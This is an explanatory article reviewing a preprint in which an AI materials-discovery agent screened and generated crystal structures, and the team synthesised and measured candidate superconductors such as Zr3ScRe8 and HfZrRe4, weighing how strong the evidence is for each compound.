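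| Compound | Rhenium sites taken by vanadium | Measured critical temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Zr2VRe3 | 1 in 4 | No bulk superconductivity |
| Zr4VRe7 | 1 in 8 | 3.5 K |
| HfZrRe4 and its two relatives | None | 5.7 to 5.9 K |

The less vanadium there was among the rhenium, the better the compound superconducted. Five compounds are too few to show whether vanadium's magnetism or the loss of rhenium is the cause, but either way it was reasonable to look for replacements on the zirconium sites instead.

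The search returned several candidates, including Zr3ScRe8, ZrScRe4, ZrSc3Re8, LuZrRe4 and TmZrRe4, all with predicted critical temperatures above 9 K. Li and colleagues chose Zr3ScRe8 because it had the highest predicted temperature of the compounds made from zirconium, scandium and rhenium. It became superconducting at 6.5 K, well below the prediction but higher than any other compound the team had made. X-ray measurements indicated that scandium had substituted for zirconium, as intended.

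Li and colleagues present this as proof that the agent can reduce 68,000 candidates to one good compound, but most of the narrowing came from the two criteria, which the researchers drew from their own experiments. Scandium is also a fairly obvious substitute for zirconium, since it forms similar compounds with many metals. The screen contributed a list of structures that fit the criteria, with stability and critical temperature already estimated, so nobody had to think of each combination and calculate it separately. Since Zr3ScRe8 came from the pretraining collection, one of the public databases must already have held a version of its structure, but there had been no reason to make it.

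### The open database

The preprint describes DAMO's free online database as the complete set of screened superconductors, but according to 赵 it also includes the crystals that the tools rejected. This makes it more useful for checking the system. With only the 68,000 candidates, outsiders could look for false alarms but not for superconductors that the tools had missed. With all the predictions, they can look up superconductors that were not among the 158 training examples and count how many the tools accepted. An even better test would be a superconductor that another laboratory reports after the predictions went online, if its crystal structure is in the database, because that result cannot have influenced the training.

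Zr3ScRe8 is the only compound that Li and colleagues report choosing from the 68,000 candidates. In July 2026, Yu Rong of DAMO told 赵 that many of the candidates had not been explored yet.

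## Generating new crystal structures and testing their stability

The screen of 2.4 million crystals could find only compounds whose structures were already in a database. For HfZrRe4, the agent started from a formula alone, which neither Elements-T nor Elements-C can assess. Elements-G, the agent's structure generator, proposes where the atoms go. Elements-E then estimates whether a compound with that structure would be stable or break up into other compounds.

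### How Elements-G learned to build crystals

Elements-G is a diffusion model, the kind many image generators use. During training, a program adds random noise to the cell and atomic positions of a real crystal, in amounts ranging from slight to enough to make the структure unrecognisable. The model learns to predict that noise. Once it can do this at every noise level, it can start from pure noise and remove a little at each step until a crystal remains.

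Elements had already learned a limited version of this task in pretraining, with a single noise level of 0.3 Å. Li and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on MP-20, a set of 45,231 crystals with at most 20 atoms per cell. The program adds no noise to the chemical elements because the user supplies the formula, leaving only the cell and atomic positions unknown.

The team adapted DiffCSP, a generator that produces a crystal's unit cell and atomic positions together. Jiao, Huang and colleagues introduced it in *Crystal Structure Prediction by Joint Equivariant Diffusion* (2023). They compare its denoising network to a force field because it moves atoms towards a low-energy arrangement. A network already trained on forces, such as Elements, is therefore a natural starting point.

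DiffCSP describes the cell with nine numbers, L, which are the x, y and z components of its three lattice vectors. The noisy cell is:

L_noisy = √a × L + √(1 − a) × ε

Here ε stands for nine random numbers drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The value of a falls from 1, where the cell is intact, to 0, where only noise is left.

### A starting cell of realistic size

The first term of this formula shrinks the cell as the noise grows. A typical metal has about 20 cubic ångströms per atom, so a cubic cell with 12 atoms is about 6.2 Å wide. When a reaches 0.25, √a is 0.5, and the average edge has halved to 3.1 Å. By the end, the cell is described by nine random numbers and has an average volume of about 1.6 cubic ångströms, while 12 atoms typically occupy about 240.

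Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues (2023) ran into this problem in *MatterGen*, which describes Microsoft's crystal generator. At high noise levels, most of their cells had tiny volumes and steep angles, with the atoms packed extremely densely. DiffCSP can handle such cells because it does not build a graph of all the copies of each atom within a certain distance. Elements does build one, so densely packed atoms produce a graph unlike that of any real crystal. Li and colleagues also warn of an "edge explosion", in which the number of connections becomes unmanageable. That risk looks smaller because their settings keep at most 20 neighbours per atom.

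They adopted MatterGen's solution, which adds a term to the formula:

L_noisy = √a × L + (1 − √a) × μI + √(1 − a) × σε

μI is a cube with edges of length μ. As the original cell fades, this cube takes its place, so the average cell keeps a sensible size. Both new quantities depend on the number of atoms, N:

μ = ∛(cN) and σ = ∛(νN)

The cube's volume is μ³ = cN, so c is the volume per atom, and ν controls how much the starting cells vary. With c at 20 cubic ångströms, the cube for 12 atoms is 6.2 Å wide, and the average edge in the example stays at that length.

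The supplement gives c as about 0.63 in its text but as 2 in the accompanying table. If the program measured lengths in ångströms, either value would put 12 atoms in a cube less than 3 Å wide. Either the program uses some other scale, or its starting cells are still far too small.

### Noise in real distances

There are two common ways to write an atom's position in a crystal. Cartesian coordinates give its distance along each of three fixed axes, in ångströms. Fractional coordinates give its position as a fraction of each cell edge, so an atom at (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) is in the middle of the cell whatever the cell's size or shape.

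DiffCSP and MatterGen both add noise to fractional coordinates. An atom that drifts out through one face of the cell re-enters through the opposite one, so 1.1 becomes 0.1. With enough noise, an atom is equally likely to be anywhere in the cell. Shifting all the atoms together leaves the crystal the same, so it should not change the probability of generating that crystal. Jiao and colleagues proved that the probability stays the same if the network is suitable. *Equivariant Diffusion for Crystal Structure Prediction* (2025) describes a later generator that also uses fractional coordinates, which do not change when the crystal rotates either.

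MatterGen's network calculates with real distances, but Zeni and colleagues chose not to add noise to them. The cell changes during diffusion, so where a drifting atom re-enters depends on the cell at that moment. To produce a training example with a given amount of noise, the program would have to simulate every earlier change to the cell. Zeni and colleagues write that this is slow, and they found part of the calculation numerically unstable.

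Li and colleagues avoid the problem by ignoring the cell's walls. Atoms move freely through space, and the program only folds them back into the cell at the very end. To stop the atoms from drifting away from the cell, the noise formula pulls them towards the centre of the cube, at μ/2 along each axis:

X_noisy = √a × X + (1 − √a) × μ/2 + √(1 − a) × ε

X contains the Cartesian positions. This matches pretraining, when Elements also learned to undo shifts in real distances, so the team could reuse the parts of the network that predict noise. But the noise process pulls positions towards one particular point, which breaks the symmetry that Jiao and colleagues had preserved. Shifting every atom by 1 Å leaves the crystal unchanged, but this noise process treats the original and shifted descriptions differently.

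The paper includes no test in which only the coordinate system changes. Elements-G did better than DiffCSP at recovering known structures, but it also had a larger network, pretraining and a better starting cell, any of which could explain the improvement.

### From noise to a structure

To generate a structure, the program draws a random cell and random positions for the atoms in the formula. Each step towards a crystal then has two parts:

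1. The network estimates the noise in the atomic positions. The program moves the atoms slightly to reduce it and adds a small random kick, leaving the cell alone.
2. The network makes a new estimate from the corrected positions. The program removes some of the noise from both the positions and the cell.

The first part gives the positions extra attention because Li and colleagues consider them more complex than the cell.

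The generator starts from a random point, so two runs can produce different structures for the same formula. Even on the easier of its two benchmarks, with lenient tolerances of 30% for cell lengths and 10° for angles, it missed about a third of the known structures. Its output is therefore best treated as a proposal. Generating several structures for each formula and keeping the one with the lowest energy would help, but the paper does not specify how many the team generated.

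### Formation energy and the convex hull

A compound with a negative formation energy can still be unstable, because the same atoms might have a lower energy as a mixture of other compounds. Researchers can check this with a convex hull.

To find the hull for two elements, researchers plot every known phase (a pure element or a compound in a particular crystal structure) by its composition and formation energy per atom. The hull is the line a string would follow if stretched tight beneath the points. The Materials Project's *phase diagrams* page explains that this line connects the stable phases and that unstable ones lie above it. With three elements, the line becomes a surface over a triangle, but the principle is the same.

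Suppose that pure A and pure B have a formation energy of 0 and the compound AB has a formation energy of −0.40 electronvolts (eV) per atom. The four atoms in a candidate with the formula A3B could instead form pure A, with two atoms at 0, and AB, with two atoms at −0.40. The average is −0.20, which is the height of the hull at A3B. If the candidate has a formation energy of −0.17, it lies 0.03 above the hull, within ElementsClaw's limit of 0.05.

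Now suppose that a compound A2B also exists, at −0.35, but is missing from the reference set. With it, the four atoms could form one atom of A and three atoms' worth of A2B, with an average of −0.26:

| Phases in the reference set | Hull at A3B (eV per atom) | Candidate's distance above it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and AB | −0.20 | 0.03 | Pass |
| A, B, AB and A2B | −0.26 | 0.09 | Fail |

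The candidate's own energy is the same in both rows. Leaving a competing phase out of the comparison can only make a candidate look more stable than it is.

This happens with real compounds. *Predicting Novel Stable Materials for Experimental Synthesis* (2026) describes a vanadium bromide structure, VBr5, that lay on the hull when the researchers compared it only with phases from the Materials Project. When they added two other vanadium bromides they had found, it lay 0.029 eV per atom above the hull. Zeni and colleagues saw a similar effect across 1,024 generated structures. About 13% lay below the Materials Project's hull, which would make them new stable phases, but only 3% lay below a hull built from a larger collection.

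The Materials Project's hull may be least complete for intermetallics, which are compounds made only of metals. All the compounds that the ElementsClaw team made are intermetallics. *Chemistry-resolved disagreement between Materials Project-compatible PBE(+U) and r2SCAN stability verdicts* (2026) found results consistent with this pattern but did not measure the gaps in the hull directly.

### What Elements-E contributes

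Elements-E predicts the candidate's energy. Li and colleagues fine-tuned it on about 12 million structures from the calculations behind the Materials Project and Alexandria. Most of the crystals used in pretraining came from OMat24, whose calculations treat the atoms' inner electrons differently, which slightly shifts the energies. The fine-tuning is meant to remove this shift, which would distort comparisons between crystals from different sources.

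To get a formation energy, the program subtracts a reference energy for each element from the crystal's total energy. The team fitted these references to the training data instead of using the calculated energies of the pure elements. If a fitted value is off, the formation energy can be negative even when the elements don't release energy as they combine. If the program uses the same references for a candidate and the competing mixture, the distance above the hull is less affected, because the error shifts both equally.

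The choice of competing phases is a bigger concern. The program looks them up in a "filtered comprehensive superconductor dataset" whose contents the paper doesn't describe. If the filter removed stable compounds because they don't superconduct, some candidates would look more stable than they are, like A3B in the first row of the table. Leaving out phases above the hull would do no harm, because they don't affect its shape. Li and colleagues also report no accuracy figure for Elements-E, so it is hard to tell how often it puts a compound on the wrong side of the 0.05 limit.

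DFT has errors of its own. *Chemistry-resolved disagreement between Materials Project-compatible PBE(+U) and r2SCAN stability verdicts* compared two versions of the approximate term in DFT. The two versions gave different stability results for 19% to 22% of known materials containing an element from the scandium-to-zinc row, and for 10% to 13% of the others. That row includes the vanadium in Zr4VRe7 and the scandium in Zr3ScRe8, but not hafnium, zirconium or rhenium.

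These errors are one reason to accept compounds slightly above the hull. *Computational Investigation of Inverse-Heusler compounds for Spintronics Applications* (2017) notes that laboratories may still be able to make such a compound if the calculated energies are wrong. Temperature is another reason, because heat favours disorder but computed hulls usually have no temperature axis, according to the Materials Project's *glossary of terms*. Elements-G has to assign either hafnium or zirconium to each site, but the two may share sites at random in a real sample of HfZrRe4. At 2,000 K, this disorder alone would stabilise the compound by about 0.04 eV per atom, nearly all of the allowed margin.

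ElementsClaw's limit of 0.05 eV per atom is fairly strict for the field. Both Zeni and colleagues and *Conditional Generative Models Enable Targeted Exploration of MAX Phase Design Space* (2026) use 0.1 eV per atom.

### The search through hafnium, zirconium and rhenium

The agent applied these tools to formulas of the form Hf_a Zr_b Re_c, where a + b + c = 12. Of the 91 such combinations, three are pure elements, 33 contain two elements, and 55 contain all three.

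Twelve is a convenient total because it divides evenly by 2, 3, 4 and 6 and is within the 20-atom limit of the generator's training data. However, the grid skips any ratio that needs a different total, such as HfZrRe3, which has five atoms, or Hf21Re25, which has 46.

For each formula, Elements-G proposed a structure and the other tools assessed it. Li and colleagues combined three of the results into a composite score:

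score = 0.5 × T_c − 0.25 × E_form − 0.25 × E_hull

T_c is the predicted critical temperature, E_form the formation energy and E_hull the distance above the hull. Since these have different units, the program first rescales each one so that its lowest value in the search becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. A higher critical temperature raises the score, while a higher formation energy or distance above the hull lowers it.

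Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose that the predicted temperatures run from 2 to 12 K, the formation energies from −0.5 to −0.1 eV per atom, and the distances above the hull from 0 to 0.4 eV per atom:

| Candidate | T_c (rescaled) | E_form (rescaled) | E_hull (rescaled) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly stable | 9 K (0.70) | −0.4 (0.25) | 0.04 (0.10) | 0.26 |
| Unstable | 12 K (1.00) | −0.4 (0.25) | 0.20 (0.50) | 0.31 |

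The unstable candidate gets the better score because its higher temperature outweighs the penalty, so the score can't replace a firm stability limit. The score also depends on which other formulas are in the search, since a single very unstable one would stretch the scale and reduce the penalty for all the others.

The score may not have affected the selection. Li and colleagues use it to colour a triangular map of the compositions, interpolating the colours between grid points. They describe the selection as a series of filters, the same ones used in the agent's routine for bare formulas. These include Elements-C, which is not part of the score.

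The agent chose HfZrRe4, HfZr3Re8 and Hf3ZrRe8. Written with 12 atoms, they turn out to be neighbours:

| Formula on the grid | Hafnium | Zirconium | Rhenium | Status before the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HfRe2 | 4 | 0 | 8 | Known superconductor |
| Hf3ZrRe8 | 3 | 1 | 8 | Chosen by the agent |
| HfZrRe4 | 2 | 2 | 8 | Chosen by the agent |
| HfZr3Re8 | 1 | 3 | 8 | Chosen by the agent |
| ZrRe2 | 0 | 4 | 8 | Known superconductor |

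The three choices are all the possible mixtures on the row between two known superconductors, HfRe2 and ZrRe2. Because hafnium and zirconium readily replace each other, a mixture was likely to be about as stable as the compounds at either end, and a good candidate for superconductivity. The agent deserves credit for narrowing 55 formulas down to three that worked, but a chemist who knew about HfRe2 and ZrRe2 could have suggested the same three without generating any structures.

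Li and colleagues call HfZrRe4 "de novo generated", meaning generated from scratch. This describes how the agent obtained the structure, but does not establish that the compound was absent from every database. They write in one place that the search covered regions "not represented in existing databases", and in another, more narrowly, that it went beyond the entries in MPDS and the kagome database. They do not report checking the larger collections used in pretraining, one of which already contained Zr3ScRe8.

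### HfZrRe, the compound that was meant to fail

As a negative control, the team also made HfZrRe, which contains equal amounts of each metal and which the agent had predicted would be unstable, at more than 0.1 eV per atom above the hull. Almost any mixture of these three metals might form a single compound, so making only the compounds predicted to be stable would not have shown whether the agent's filter could distinguish stable from unstable ones. Under the same conditions as the other samples, HfZrRe separated into several phases.

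The result agrees with the prediction, but HfZrRe was an easy case to reject because its value was more than twice the limit of 0.05. A compound at 0.06 or 0.07 would have been a better test of whether that limit is right.

Separation in the furnace is also weaker evidence of instability than it seems. Hf21Re25 separated too until the team adjusted the starting proportions, and they don't report trying this for HfZrRe.

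### Two structures for Zr4VRe7

Zr4VRe7 was already in GNoME, Google DeepMind's collection of predicted crystals, with an orthorhombic structure, in which the unit cell's three edges meet at right angles and generally differ in length. ElementsClaw instead predicted a hexagonal structure, in which two equal edges meet at 120° and the third is perpendicular to both. The agent estimated that the hexagonal structure had a lower energy, and X-ray measurements of the team's sample matched it.

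A database can easily list the wrong structure for a predicted compound. DFT can adjust a proposed structure until the forces on its atoms vanish, but this usually leads to the nearest low-energy arrangement, which may not be the lowest overall. Elements-G starts from noise, so it isn't tied to an existing proposal. If the hexagonal structure does have lower energy, GNoME's hull was missing that phase, and the orthorhombic version had looked more stable than it was.

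Li and colleagues present this as evidence that the agent can "identify and correct structural inconsistencies in existing datasets". The example supports their claim, but they do not report the energy difference between the two structures or confirm it with DFT. Competing structures of one compound often differ in energy by only a few thousandths of an electronvolt per atom, which may be too little for a neural network to rank them reliably.

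The two structures may also be closely related, even though one is hexagonal and the other orthorhombic. A hexagonal crystal can be described with a rectangular cell, and a slight distortion or a different arrangement of vanadium among the rhenium sites is enough to make it orthorhombic. Comparing the atomic positions would show whether the agent found a new framework or a more symmetrical version of GNoME's.

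## Making and measuring the compounds

The team made eight compositions. The agent had predicted that seven would superconduct and that the eighth, HfZrRe, would be unstable. For each sample, the team had to check whether the metals had formed the predicted crystal. If the sample superconducted, they also had to show that the crystal was responsible and not a trace of another compound.

### Melting the metals

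These metals are hard to combine because their melting points are far apart. Scandium melts at about 1,540 °C, zirconium at 1,855 °C, hafnium at 2,230 °C and rhenium at nearly 3,190 °C. Few furnaces get that hot, and molten zirconium reacts with most ceramic crucibles. Laboratories therefore use arc melting, in which an electric arc like a welder's melts the metal within seconds. The metal sits on a water-cooled copper block, which stays too cold to melt or to react with it.

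Li and colleagues weighed the powders in a glove box filled with argon, because zirconium and hafnium readily take up oxygen when hot or finely divided. They pressed the mixture into 3-gram pellets at two tonnes per square centimetre and melted these, again under argon. The side touching the copper stays cooler, so they turned each ingot over and remelted it at least eight times to even out the composition.

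An ingot on cold copper also solidifies fast, which can leave strain and small variations in composition. After arc melting, many laboratories anneal the ingot, keeping it hot for days so that its atoms can rearrange. The paper's description of the synthesis doesn't mention annealing. That may be one reason why the resistance of these samples falls over a range of 0.6 to 1 K instead of all at once.

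Some of the scandium in Zr3ScRe8 could evaporate during repeated melting, because scandium boils at about 2,830 °C, well below rhenium's melting point. A 3-gram pellet contains only about 75 milligrams of scandium, and the methods section lists no chemical analysis of the finished ingots, so they may contain slightly less scandium than the formula indicates. This hardly matters for whether the sample superconducts, but it would matter for measuring how much scandium changes the critical temperature.

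### The extra hafnium in Hf21Re25

For seven of the samples, the team mixed the metals in the proportions of the formula. With Hf21Re25, this produced both the intended compound and HfRe2. HfRe2 also superconducts, at a higher temperature, and would have masked the signal from Hf21Re25.

The formula has 0.84 hafnium atoms per rhenium atom. Li and colleagues tried ratios of 1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4, and got the purest product at 1.2. They don't explain why extra hafnium helps. Probably HfRe2 crystallises first as the melt cools, and the ingot then solidifies before those crystals can react with the remaining liquid. A melt with more hafnium would favour the intended compound from the start.

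The reported purity seems too high for the starting mixture. At a ratio of 1.2 hafnium atoms to each rhenium atom, the melt has 0.36 more hafnium atoms per rhenium atom than the compound can hold, and this excess makes up about 16% of all the atoms. Yet the team reports a purity above 95%, with only a minor trace of elemental hafnium. Hafnium's boiling point is far too high for that much of it to have evaporated. Grinding is one possible explanation. Compounds like Hf21Re25 are usually brittle and crush easily, while hafnium is ductile and tends to stay in lumps, so the powder that went into the X-ray machine may have held less hafnium than the ingot did.

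### What the X-rays can distinguish

Powder X-ray diffraction identifies a crystal from the distances between its planes of atoms. X-rays reflected from parallel planes reinforce one another only at certain angles, given by Bragg's law:

wavelength = 2 × d × sin θ

Here d is the distance between the planes and θ is the angle between the beam and the planes. The team used X-rays from a copper source, with a wavelength of 1.54 Å. At this wavelength, planes 2.3 Å apart produce a peak at 39° from the beam's original direction (twice θ). The grains of a powder point in every direction, so one scan records peaks from all the sets of planes.

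In Rietveld refinement, a program calculates the full pattern for a proposed structure and adjusts the cell and the atomic positions until the calculated pattern fits the measured one as well as possible. The usual measure of the misfit is:

R_wp = √[ Σ w (y_obs − y_calc)² / Σ w y_obs² ]

y_obs and y_calc are the measured and calculated intensities at each angle, and w gives more weight to the more precise readings. Li and colleagues report about 6% for Hf21Re25 and about 5% for Zr4VRe7, which are good values for a laboratory instrument. A low R_wp means that the proposed structure accounts for the pattern, but a closely related structure might do nearly as well. For Zr4VRe7, the obvious rival is the orthorhombic structure in Google DeepMind's GNoME collection. The team gives no R_wp for it. A large orthorhombic distortion would have split some of the peaks in two and been hard to miss, but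 a slight one might not show.

X-rays scatter from electrons, so atoms with very different numbers of electrons are easy to tell apart. In Zr3ScRe8, scandium has 21 electrons, zirconium 40 and rhenium 75. If scandium sits on the zirconium sites, as predicted, those sites average about 35 electrons each. If scandium had changed places with rhenium, the average would be about 49. The refinement should separate these cases easily, so the team's conclusion that scandium replaced zirconium is believable.

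Hafnium and rhenium are harder to tell apart because they have similar numbers of electrons, 72 and 75. Diffraction therefore gives little evidence of which one occupies a given site in Hf21Re25 or HfZrRe4. The best reason to trust the site assignments is that hafnium atoms are considerably larger and would not fit well on the rhenium sites.

For the three hafnium–zirconium compounds, the X-rays confirmed the framework that the agent had proposed, but probably not the exact arrangement of the two metals within it. Elements-G put hafnium on some sites and zirconium on others, but the paper calls these samples "substitutional solid solutions", meaning that the two metals share the sites at random.

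### Measuring resistance

To measure resistance, the team cut thin slices from the ingots, polished them and attached four fine copper wires with silver paste. Two wires carry the current and the other two measure the voltage. Almost no current flows through the voltage wires, so the resistance of the contacts does not affect the reading.

A superconducting transition spans a range of temperatures, so a resistance curve gives both the onset, where resistance begins to drop, and the lower temperature where it reaches zero. The onset looks more impressive but is less reliable, because a small part of the sample with a slightly different composition or more strain can start the drop at a higher temperature. Zero resistance requires an unbroken superconducting path between the voltage wires, but that path can be thin.

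### Measuring how much of the sample superconducts

The magnetic test gives a better idea of how much of the sample is superconducting. Li and colleagues packed powder into a small cylindrical capsule, applied a weak oscillating magnetic field and measured the susceptibility, χ, which is the sample's magnetisation divided by the field. In their units, the shielding fraction is −4πχ, which is 1 if the whole sample screens out the field and 0.5 if half of it does.

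The raw reading for Zr3ScRe8 was −1.49, which would mean that 149% of the sample was superconducting. The sample's shape causes this. A superconductor forces the field to go around it, which makes the field at its edges stronger than the field the instrument applies. *Meissner-London susceptibility of superconducting right circular cylinders in an axial magnetic field* (2021) treats the total field as the sum of the applied field and this extra "demagnetizing" field.

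The size of the effect depends on a demagnetising factor, N, which is near 0 for a long needle pointing along the field and near 1 for a flat disc facing it. The team took its formula for a cylinder of height H and diameter D from Prozorov and Kogan (2017), *Effective Demagnetization Factors of Diamagnetic Samples of Various Shapes*:

N = 1 / (1 + 1.6 × H/D)

They then corrected the reading with:

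4πχ_true = 4πχ_obs / (1 − N × 4πχ_obs)

For Zr3ScRe8, the corrected value is −0.92, which implies a demagnetizing factor of about 0.42, since −1.49 / (1 + 0.42 × 1.49) ≈ −0.92. That factor corresponds to a cylinder slightly shorter than it is wide.

This correction assumes a solid cylinder, but the sample was a packed powder. If the grains screened the field separately, each would behave more like a small sphere, for which N is one-third, and the corrected value would be −1.00. The sample's shape is also somewhat uncertain, and a 20% error in the ratio of height to diameter would put the result between 88% and 96%. Neither uncertainty changes the conclusion that nearly all of the Zr3ScRe8 sample screened the field.

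Two other effects can distort the shielding fraction. A grain with a superconducting skin and an ordinary core screens its whole volume, which makes the fraction too high. The fraction can also be too low, because a magnetic field always penetrates a thin surface layer, typically a few tenths of a micrometre deep in alloys of this kind. If that depth is 0.4 micrometres, a fully superconducting grain 2 micrometres across screens only about a quarter as strongly as a large one.

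### Results for the eight compositions

A dash means that the paper's text and tables give no value.

| Composition | Predicted critical temperature (K) | Resistance starts to fall (K) | Resistance reaches zero (K) | Magnetic onset (K) | Shielding, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zr3ScRe8 | Above 9 | 6.8 | 6.0 | 6.5 | 92% |
| HfZrRe4 | Above 4 | 6.7 | 6.1 | 5.9 | 94% |
| HfZr3Re8 | Above 4 | – | – | 5.9 | 24% |
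| Hf3ZrRe8 | Above 4 | – | – | 5.7 | 24% |
| Zr4VRe7 | – | – | – | 3.5 | 57% |
| Hf21Re25 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3% |
| Zr2VRe3 | 11.1 | – | – | 8.5, from a trace of the sample | 1% or less |
| HfZrRe | – | – | – | Separated into several phases | – |

Six of the eight superconducted, but DAMO announced four. According to the paper's introduction, three of the six (HfZrRe4, HfZr3Re8 and Hf3ZrRe8) are solid solutions of hafnium and zirconium in different proportions, so the team counts them as one discovery, represented by HfZrRe4. This is fair, since otherwise anyone could claim more discoveries by slightly changing the proportions.

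The transition temperatures in the preprint's abstract have also changed since the first version, from 6.8 K to 6.5 K for Zr3ScRe8 and from 6.7 K to 5.9 K for HfZrRe4. The older figures match the temperatures at which the resistance starts to fall, and the newer ones match those at which the magnetic response begins. The figures fell because the team switched to a stricter definition, which was clearly the right choice for HfZrRe4. On cooling, its resistance reached zero at 6.1 K, before the powder showed any magnetic response, so only a very small part of the material can be superconducting above 5.9 K.

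Li and colleagues say that resistance gives slightly higher transition temperatures than magnetism because a continuous superconducting path typically forms before the bulk responds. That fits HfZrRe4 but not Zr3ScRe8 or Hf21Re25, where the magnetic response began about half a kelvin above the temperature at which resistance reached zero. This is not a concern, because separate grains can screen a field before they connect into a path, and the two tests used different pieces of material, a slice of the ingot and a powder. But it does mean that a third significant figure in these temperatures would be meaningless, and even the second is slightly uncertain.

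The main text and the supplement disagree on two shielding fractions. For Zr4VRe7, the main text gives a value above 70% at 2 K, while the supplement gives a corrected value of 57%. The higher figure is probably the raw reading, because a corrected 57% corresponds to a raw 75% if the demagnetising factor is the same as for Zr3ScRe8. For Zr2VRe3, the main text gives about 0.3% and the supplement 0.99%. The correction cannot explain this difference, because it changes such small readings by less than 1% of their value. One value is presumably a mistake or comes from a different measurement, but both are tiny.

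### Predicted and measured temperatures

Every specific transition temperature predicted in the paper was too high. The highest, 11.1 K, was for Zr2VRe3, the only intact compound that did not superconduct in bulk. For the three hafnium–zirconium compounds, the text gives only the 4 K minimum they had to pass, and all three exceeded it.

The McMillan–Allen–Dynes formula can be used to convert these errors in critical temperature into errors in electron–phonon coupling. With a typical vibration frequency of 200 K, a critical temperature of 9 K corresponds to a coupling of about 0.78, and 6.5 K to about 0.68. The difference of 0.1 for Zr3ScRe8 is a typical error for Elements-T, whose average error on this quantity is 0.08. For Hf21Re25, which had a critical temperature of 2.5 K instead of 6.9 K, the difference is about 0.2. That error is larger, but not a strange one for a crystal with 46 atoms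 in its formula when the training crystals had about five.

### Does vanadium explain the failure of Zr2VRe3?

The team made Zr2VRe3, and X-rays confirmed its structure. It showed a weak magnetic transition at 8.5 K, a higher temperature than any of the confirmed superconductors reached, but only about 1% of the sample's volume contributed. Li and colleagues attribute the signal to a trace impurity, which they don't identify. One possibility is ZrV2, which superconducts between 8 and 9 K and contains only metals that were in the melt.

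The team's explanation is that magnetic vanadium in the compound breaks up the electron pairs needed for superconductivity. This has to be consistent with Zr4VRe7, which has half as much vanadium and superconducts at 3.5 K.

The two results can be reconciled if the amount of vanadium matters. In 1960 the Soviet physicists Alexei Abrikosov and Lev Gor'kov calculated that adding magnetic atoms to a superconductor lowers its critical temperature faster and faster, until it reaches zero at a critical concentration. If the vanadium-free compound would superconduct at 5.9 K, as HfZrRe4 does, their theory puts Zr4VRe7, which superconducts at 3.5 K, at just over half of the critical concentration. Zr2VRe3 has twice as much vanadium, which puts it just past the limit, so it would not superconduct at any temperature. This is only a rough check, because the theory deals with magnetic atoms scattered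 thinly through a metal, but the result is consistent with the vanadium explanation.

A simpler explanation also fits the results. Losing the rhenium that vanadium replaces may in itself lower the transition temperature. Replacing one rhenium atom in eight lowered it by about 2.4 K. If replacing two in eight lowers it by twice as much, Zr2VRe3 would superconduct only below about 1.1 K. The team would have missed this, because the only temperature the paper states for a shielding measurement is 2 K, and instruments of this type usually stop at about 1.8 K.

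There are also reasons to doubt that the vanadium is magnetic. Pure vanadium is a superconductor, with a critical temperature of 5.4 K. The paper's own list of known superconductors includes five vanadium compounds, one of which, V3Ga, reaches 15 K with three vanadium atoms in every four. If Elements-T went wrong because it ignores magnetism in vanadium, its predictions for such compounds should tend to be too high:

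| Compound | Predicted (K) | Measured (K) |
|---|---|---|
| VRu | 19.0 | 4.2 |
| V3Ga | 11.7 | 15 |
| AlV3 | 7.8 | 10.4 |
| V3Pb | 7.5 | 3.7 |
| AlV2N | 6.0 | 15.7 |

Three of the five are too low. The list includes only superconductors, so it leaves out any vanadium compound in which magnetism prevented superconductivity. A vanadium atom can also be magnetic in one crystal and not in another. Still, the explanation needs direct evidence. The simplest test would be to measure how Zr2VRe3 responds to a magnetic field well above 10 K, since the response of magnetic atoms grows in a characteristic way as they cool. Another would be a DFT calculation that lets the electron spins on vanadium line up, but the paper reports neither test.

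### How strong the evidence is for each compound

The evidence is by far the strongest for Zr3ScRe8 and HfZrRe4. Diffraction showed almost nothing but the intended crystal, the resistance fell to zero, and more than 90% of the powder screened the magnetic field. An impurity would have to make up most of the sample to screen that much, barring an unusual coincidence such as a superconducting coating on nearly every grain. The compounds themselves are therefore very likely superconductors.

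The paper gives no resistance data for Zr4VRe7, so the evidence that it superconducts comes from the magnetic test, which is the more informative of the two. The shielding fraction of 57% is far too large to come from an impurity that X-ray diffraction missed, since laboratory diffraction usually detects anything above a few per cent. Part of the sample may not superconduct, perhaps because the vanadium is unevenly spread and some grains have too much of it.

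HfZr3Re8 and Hf3ZrRe8 are a bit puzzling because they screen only a quarter of their volume, while HfZrRe4 screens nearly all of its volume. Yet they sit on either side of HfZrRe4 in composition, have the same framework and superconduct at almost the same temperature. Finer powder could explain the difference, but the paper gives no grain sizes. A quarter is still too much to come from a hidden impurity, and it would be strange if two compounds so similar to a good superconductor were not superconductors themselves. The headline leaves out both compounds, so this uncertainty matters little.

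The evidence for Hf21Re25 is weak. Its shielding fraction is only 3%, and its stated purity allows for 5% of other material, so impurities could account for the signal. The supplement nevertheless describes the magnetic curves of all six compounds as "definitive evidence" of their transitions. It cites the 1% signal from Zr2VRe3 as a sign that bulk superconductivity is absent, although the difference between 3% and 1% is weak support for opposite conclusions.

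Temperature gives a better reason to treat the two compounds differently. Zr2VRe3's signal appeared at 8.5 K and stayed at about 1%, even though the sample was cooled by more than another 6 K. Hf21Re25's signal appeared at 2.5 K, probably just above the lowest temperature the instrument could reach, and its resistance did not hit zero until 2.0 K. If the whole sample was only starting to superconduct when the measurement ended, its 3% signal is about what one would expect.

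The zero resistance is evidence that the compound superconducts, but weaker evidence than it would be in a purer ingot. Li and colleagues dismiss the leftover hafnium as a source of the signal because pure hafnium superconducts only below 0.12 K. But hafnium that solidified from this melt would probably contain some dissolved rhenium, and small additions of other metals can raise the critical temperatures of titanium and zirconium, hafnium's close chemical relatives, by several kelvin. The hafnium would also solidify last, filling the gaps between the grains, where it could form a continuous path for the current. There would have been plenty of it to do so if the surplus in the ingot was as large as the starting ratio implies.

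This is a guess, and it is probably still more likely that Hf21Re25 itself superconducts at about 2.5 K. HfRe2 does not seem to be the source of the signal, because it would have shown up at a higher temperature. Measurements in a refrigerator that reaches 0.5 K would settle the matter. If the compound is a bulk superconductor, the shielding should climb towards 100% on further cooling. The heat capacity should also jump at the transition by an amount proportional to the superconducting volume, and a thin network between the grains could not produce so large a jump.

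## How the four compounds relate to superconductors already known

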